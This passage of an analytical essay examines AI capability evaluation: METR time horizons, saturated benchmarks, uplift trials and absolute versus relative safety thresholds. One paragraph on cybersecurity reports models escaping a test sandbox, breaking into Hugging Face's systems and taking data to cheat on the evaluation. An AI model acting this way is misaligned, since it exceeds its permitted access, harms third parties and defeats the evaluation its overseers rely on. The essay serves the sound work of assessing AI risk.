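Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's horizon, α sets the steepness of the curve, and σ is the same function as in item response theory. The result depends on *h* and *t* only through their ratio, so if every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon will be too. The models' order stays the same, and so does the rate at which horizons double from one generation to the next.

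In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time in METR's data changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical spread between people, moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a model's measured horizon were five hours, its true horizon could then be anywhere from about two hours to eleven and a half. METR's template for a safety framework puts a cyber threshold at eight hours, so an error of that size could put a model on the wrong side of it.

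We don't know which way the error goes. METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about the context of a task than someone who does similar work every day. But METR's averages leave out failed human attempts, and including them raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent in ErnestScribbler's analysis. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for noise in the task lengths might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30 percent, but it couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent.

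### Tests that the best models have outgrown

A test saturates when the best models pass nearly every item. In May 2026, METR published an early measurement of the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR could only place the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, with a wide interval.

The difficulty comes from how METR calculates a horizon, which is the task length at which a model's fitted success rate falls to 50 percent. If the model still passes most of the longest tasks, that length lies beyond nearly all the data, and a few successes or failures can change the estimate a lot. The problem had already appeared with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives that model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

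METR's human times are also least certain for its longest tasks. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Having two people attempt each of the other 26 would take at least 416 hours of expert work, even if every attempt succeeded. Having too few tasks was already a problem before the ceiling became one. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range that contained only 14 of METR's tasks.

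Models have also reached the ceiling on some biology tests. On the robot task in ABC-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both succeeded in all ten runs. A model with a true success rate of 74 percent would do this about 5 percent of the time, so the two models' true rates could still differ considerably. Scores are further from the maximum on the benchmark's hardest task, which involves getting DNA orders past suppliers' safety screening. But Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every sample of it, so it can't rank them either.

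Anthropic has had similar trouble with its tests. By Opus 4.5, its cyber tests were mostly saturated. By Opus 4.6, its tests of automated AI research could no longer show that a model was below the company's threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who judged that the model couldn't automate that work.

Ceilings also undermine rules that compare a new model with a reference model. If the reference scores 100 percent, no model can score higher, so a rule that exempts any model scoring no higher than the reference will exempt every model. A company using the EU Code's exemption could meet the benchmark condition this way, although the Code's other conditions might still reveal the difference between the models. Before comparing the two, the evaluator should therefore check that the reference fails enough items for a more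 capable model to score higher.

Harder tasks are the obvious solution, but they can be too hard to separate the models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR had by then added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one of them required models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A task that every model fails provides evidence about the models' level but can't rank them. The same is true of the simulated networks in OpenAI's gpt-oss comparison, where every model scored zero without hints.

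### How much more capable the next model is

Even a correct order doesn't show whether the top model is slightly or vastly more capable than the next. Lewis compares benchmarks to school exams. If one student gets six out of ten questions right and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to say 50 percent better. An evaluator can judge the order from scores that tend to rise with capability, but needs to know exactly how scores and capability are related to judge the size of the gap.

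The size of the gap matters because small differences on single steps can become large ones over a whole attack. Suppose an attack has ten independent steps and fails if the model gets any of them wrong.

| Success on a single step | Success on the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising the single-step success rate from 80 to 90 percent adds 24 points to the success rate for the whole attack. Raising it from 90 to 99 percent, a slightly smaller gain on the test, adds about 55. Someone who saw only the single-step scores would probably think the two gains were about equally important.

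Lewis shows that time horizons don't solve this problem, even though hours are a natural unit. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability rose in proportion to the horizon, this update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same update is only 1.3 doublings. Both scales put the models in the same order, and we can't determine from the data which scale is right.

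Equal ratios between time horizons can also reflect unequal gains in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are only a little harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

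Evaluators could instead measure the gap by what people can do with each model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. A company or regulator can interpret a speedup more easily than a gap in points. But the pilot used a single task, and the gap could be much smaller or larger on others.

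### When the reference model was misjudged

Under a relative rule, any mistake about the reference model carries over to the models compared with it. In the five-model example, suppose the company fully assesses K, finds that it scores 50 percent, and accepts it as a safe reference. The company then exempts L, M and N from further testing because they score lower. All three comparisons are correct, but L would reach 65 percent with better tools, so the company has exempted a dangerous model.

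If the test understates the reference by *e* points and the company's threshold is *c*, the reference's true level could be almost as high as *c* + *e*. The same is true of any model the company exempts for being no more capable than the reference. More precise comparisons wouldn't help, because the error is in the reference's measured level.

Relative rules also make mistakes occur together. Suppose a company has ten equally capable models, all of them dangerous, and each full assessment has a 5 percent chance of wrongly clearing a model. If the company assesses all ten separately and the errors are independent, it has about a 40 percent chance of clearing at least one, but almost no chance of clearing all ten. If it assesses one model and judges the other nine by comparison, the chance of any mistake falls to 5 percent, but a mistake would clear all ten models.

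The contrast would be smaller in practice. The same team would probably use the same tools in all ten assessments, so weak elicitation could cause it to misjudge every model even without a shared reference.

An error can also spread between companies. OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss was below its High threshold relied partly on o3 being below it, and Meta later used gpt-oss as one of its own reference models. None of the published results discussed here show that OpenAI misjudged o3. If it did, OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss and Meta's later conclusion would both need to be rechecked. Companies could make this easier by recording which releases depend on each reference model and retesting the reference whenever elicitation improves. That would usually take less work than retesting every model that depends on it.

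### What gives a score an absolute meaning

To learn what a score means in absolute terms, evaluators need evidence from outside the ranking. The most common kind is a comparison with human experts. For ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a relevant PhD or similar industry experience and gave them up to five hours per task. In 175 hours of work, the experts averaged 33 percent on designing DNA fragments, 22 percent on evading screening and 20 percent on programming the robot. Every model that produced results beat the median expert.

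This is good evidence that the models can do work experts find difficult, but weaker evidence that they have surpassed experts in biology. The tasks also require programming, and some experts lost marks through programming mistakes. Only nine people completed the robot task. With more time or a different group of experts, the human scores might have been considerably higher.

Expert scores also don't show what a novice could do with a model's help. Researchers study this with "uplift" trials, which usually give some participants a model and others only the internet. Chan and colleagues review three such studies, and CSIS describes another from the UK AI Security Institute.

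| Study | What participants did | Effect of having a model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with GPT-4 | 100 people answered questions about creating biological threats | At most a mild gain in accuracy, not significant |
| UK AI Security Institute, reported in 2025 | Non-experts wrote a protocol for recovering a virus | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol |
| Laboratory trial with models from mid-2025 | 153 novices carried out parts of a virology workflow | No significant effect on completing the tasks, with modest gains in intermediate progress |
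| Study published in 2026 | Novices worked on eight sets of biology tasks on a computer | 4.16 times more accurate |

The two large ratios are similar in size but measure different things. Multiplying someone's odds of success by 4.7 raises a 20 percent chance to 54 percent, while multiplying the chance itself by 4.16 raises it to 83 percent. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing the studies' estimates directly, because some studies involve writing and others involve physical work.

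Models may still help at the bench, despite the laboratory result. If a model raised the completion rate from 10 to 20 percent, a trial with 153 people in two equal groups would find a significant effect only about 40 percent of the time. Chan and colleagues also cite a later argument that such trials understate the risk, because hands-on skill is less of a barrier than many people assume.

These studies only partly match the levels that benchmarks suggest. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the leading model scored 43.8 percent, while virologists answering questions in their own specialties scored 22.1 percent. The 153-person trial doesn't support the conclusion that a novice with such a model could do a virologist's laboratory work. The gains in written and computer-based work were much larger and fit the benchmark results better.

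The studies in the table provide hardly any evidence about the order of models, because they compare people with a model to people without one. The two from 2025 and 2026 that involved only desk work found larger effects than the GPT-4 study, as one would expect if newer models help more, but their tasks also differed. A trial has to include at least two models to test their order. METR's pilot did this for AI research. Reflection's trial of Beam and Kimi K3 did it for biology but was too small to show which model helps novices more.

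In cybersecurity, practical tests can come much closer to the harm itself, because real attacks also take place on computers. Some of the most direct evidence came from an accident. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models taking an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment. OpenAI's preliminary account is that the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and took information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. This showed that the models could compromise a real company, regardless of how they ranked against other models.

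Benchmarks can also make models look more capable than they are. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its capability index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons inferred from benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this difference is probably due to the tasks, since METR's are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while work inside a company is often messier. An absolute rule based on benchmarks could therefore restrict a model that isn't dangerous, even if the benchmarks rank it correctly.

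### The case for relative rules

Many absolute thresholds are too vague to apply consistently, so these problems don't show that companies should use only absolute rules. Anthropic's threshold for automating a researcher's work sounds definite, but once the tests had saturated, the decision depended on how 16 employees interpreted it.

The level at which a model becomes dangerous also depends on who is using it, as in the uranium enrichment example from CSIS, so a single threshold can't be right for both a novice and a state weapons programme.

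Absolute levels are also hard for outsiders to verify. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to information about how much AI was speeding up its research. Newsroom America reports that the assessment suggested AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and METR noted that much of it could reasonably be interpreted in more than one way. By contrast, outside researchers with the test can rerun a comparison of two public models.

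Comparisons between models can also be somewhat more precise than individual scores, because models tend to fail the same tasks. For time horizons, however, METR (2026) describes the error bars on comparisons as only a bit smaller, and adds that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best.

Relative rules are easiest to defend when many people have used the reference model for a long time without serious harm. This record is absolute evidence that doesn't depend on test scores. It is weaker if few capable attackers have tried to misuse the reference model, or if that model had safeguards that the new one lacks.

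A relative rule still requires an absolute judgement about the reference model. But a company that has to make this judgement only once can make it more carefully, using methods that would be too slow and expensive for every release, such as expert baselines, a large trial with novices and repeated attempts at elicitation.
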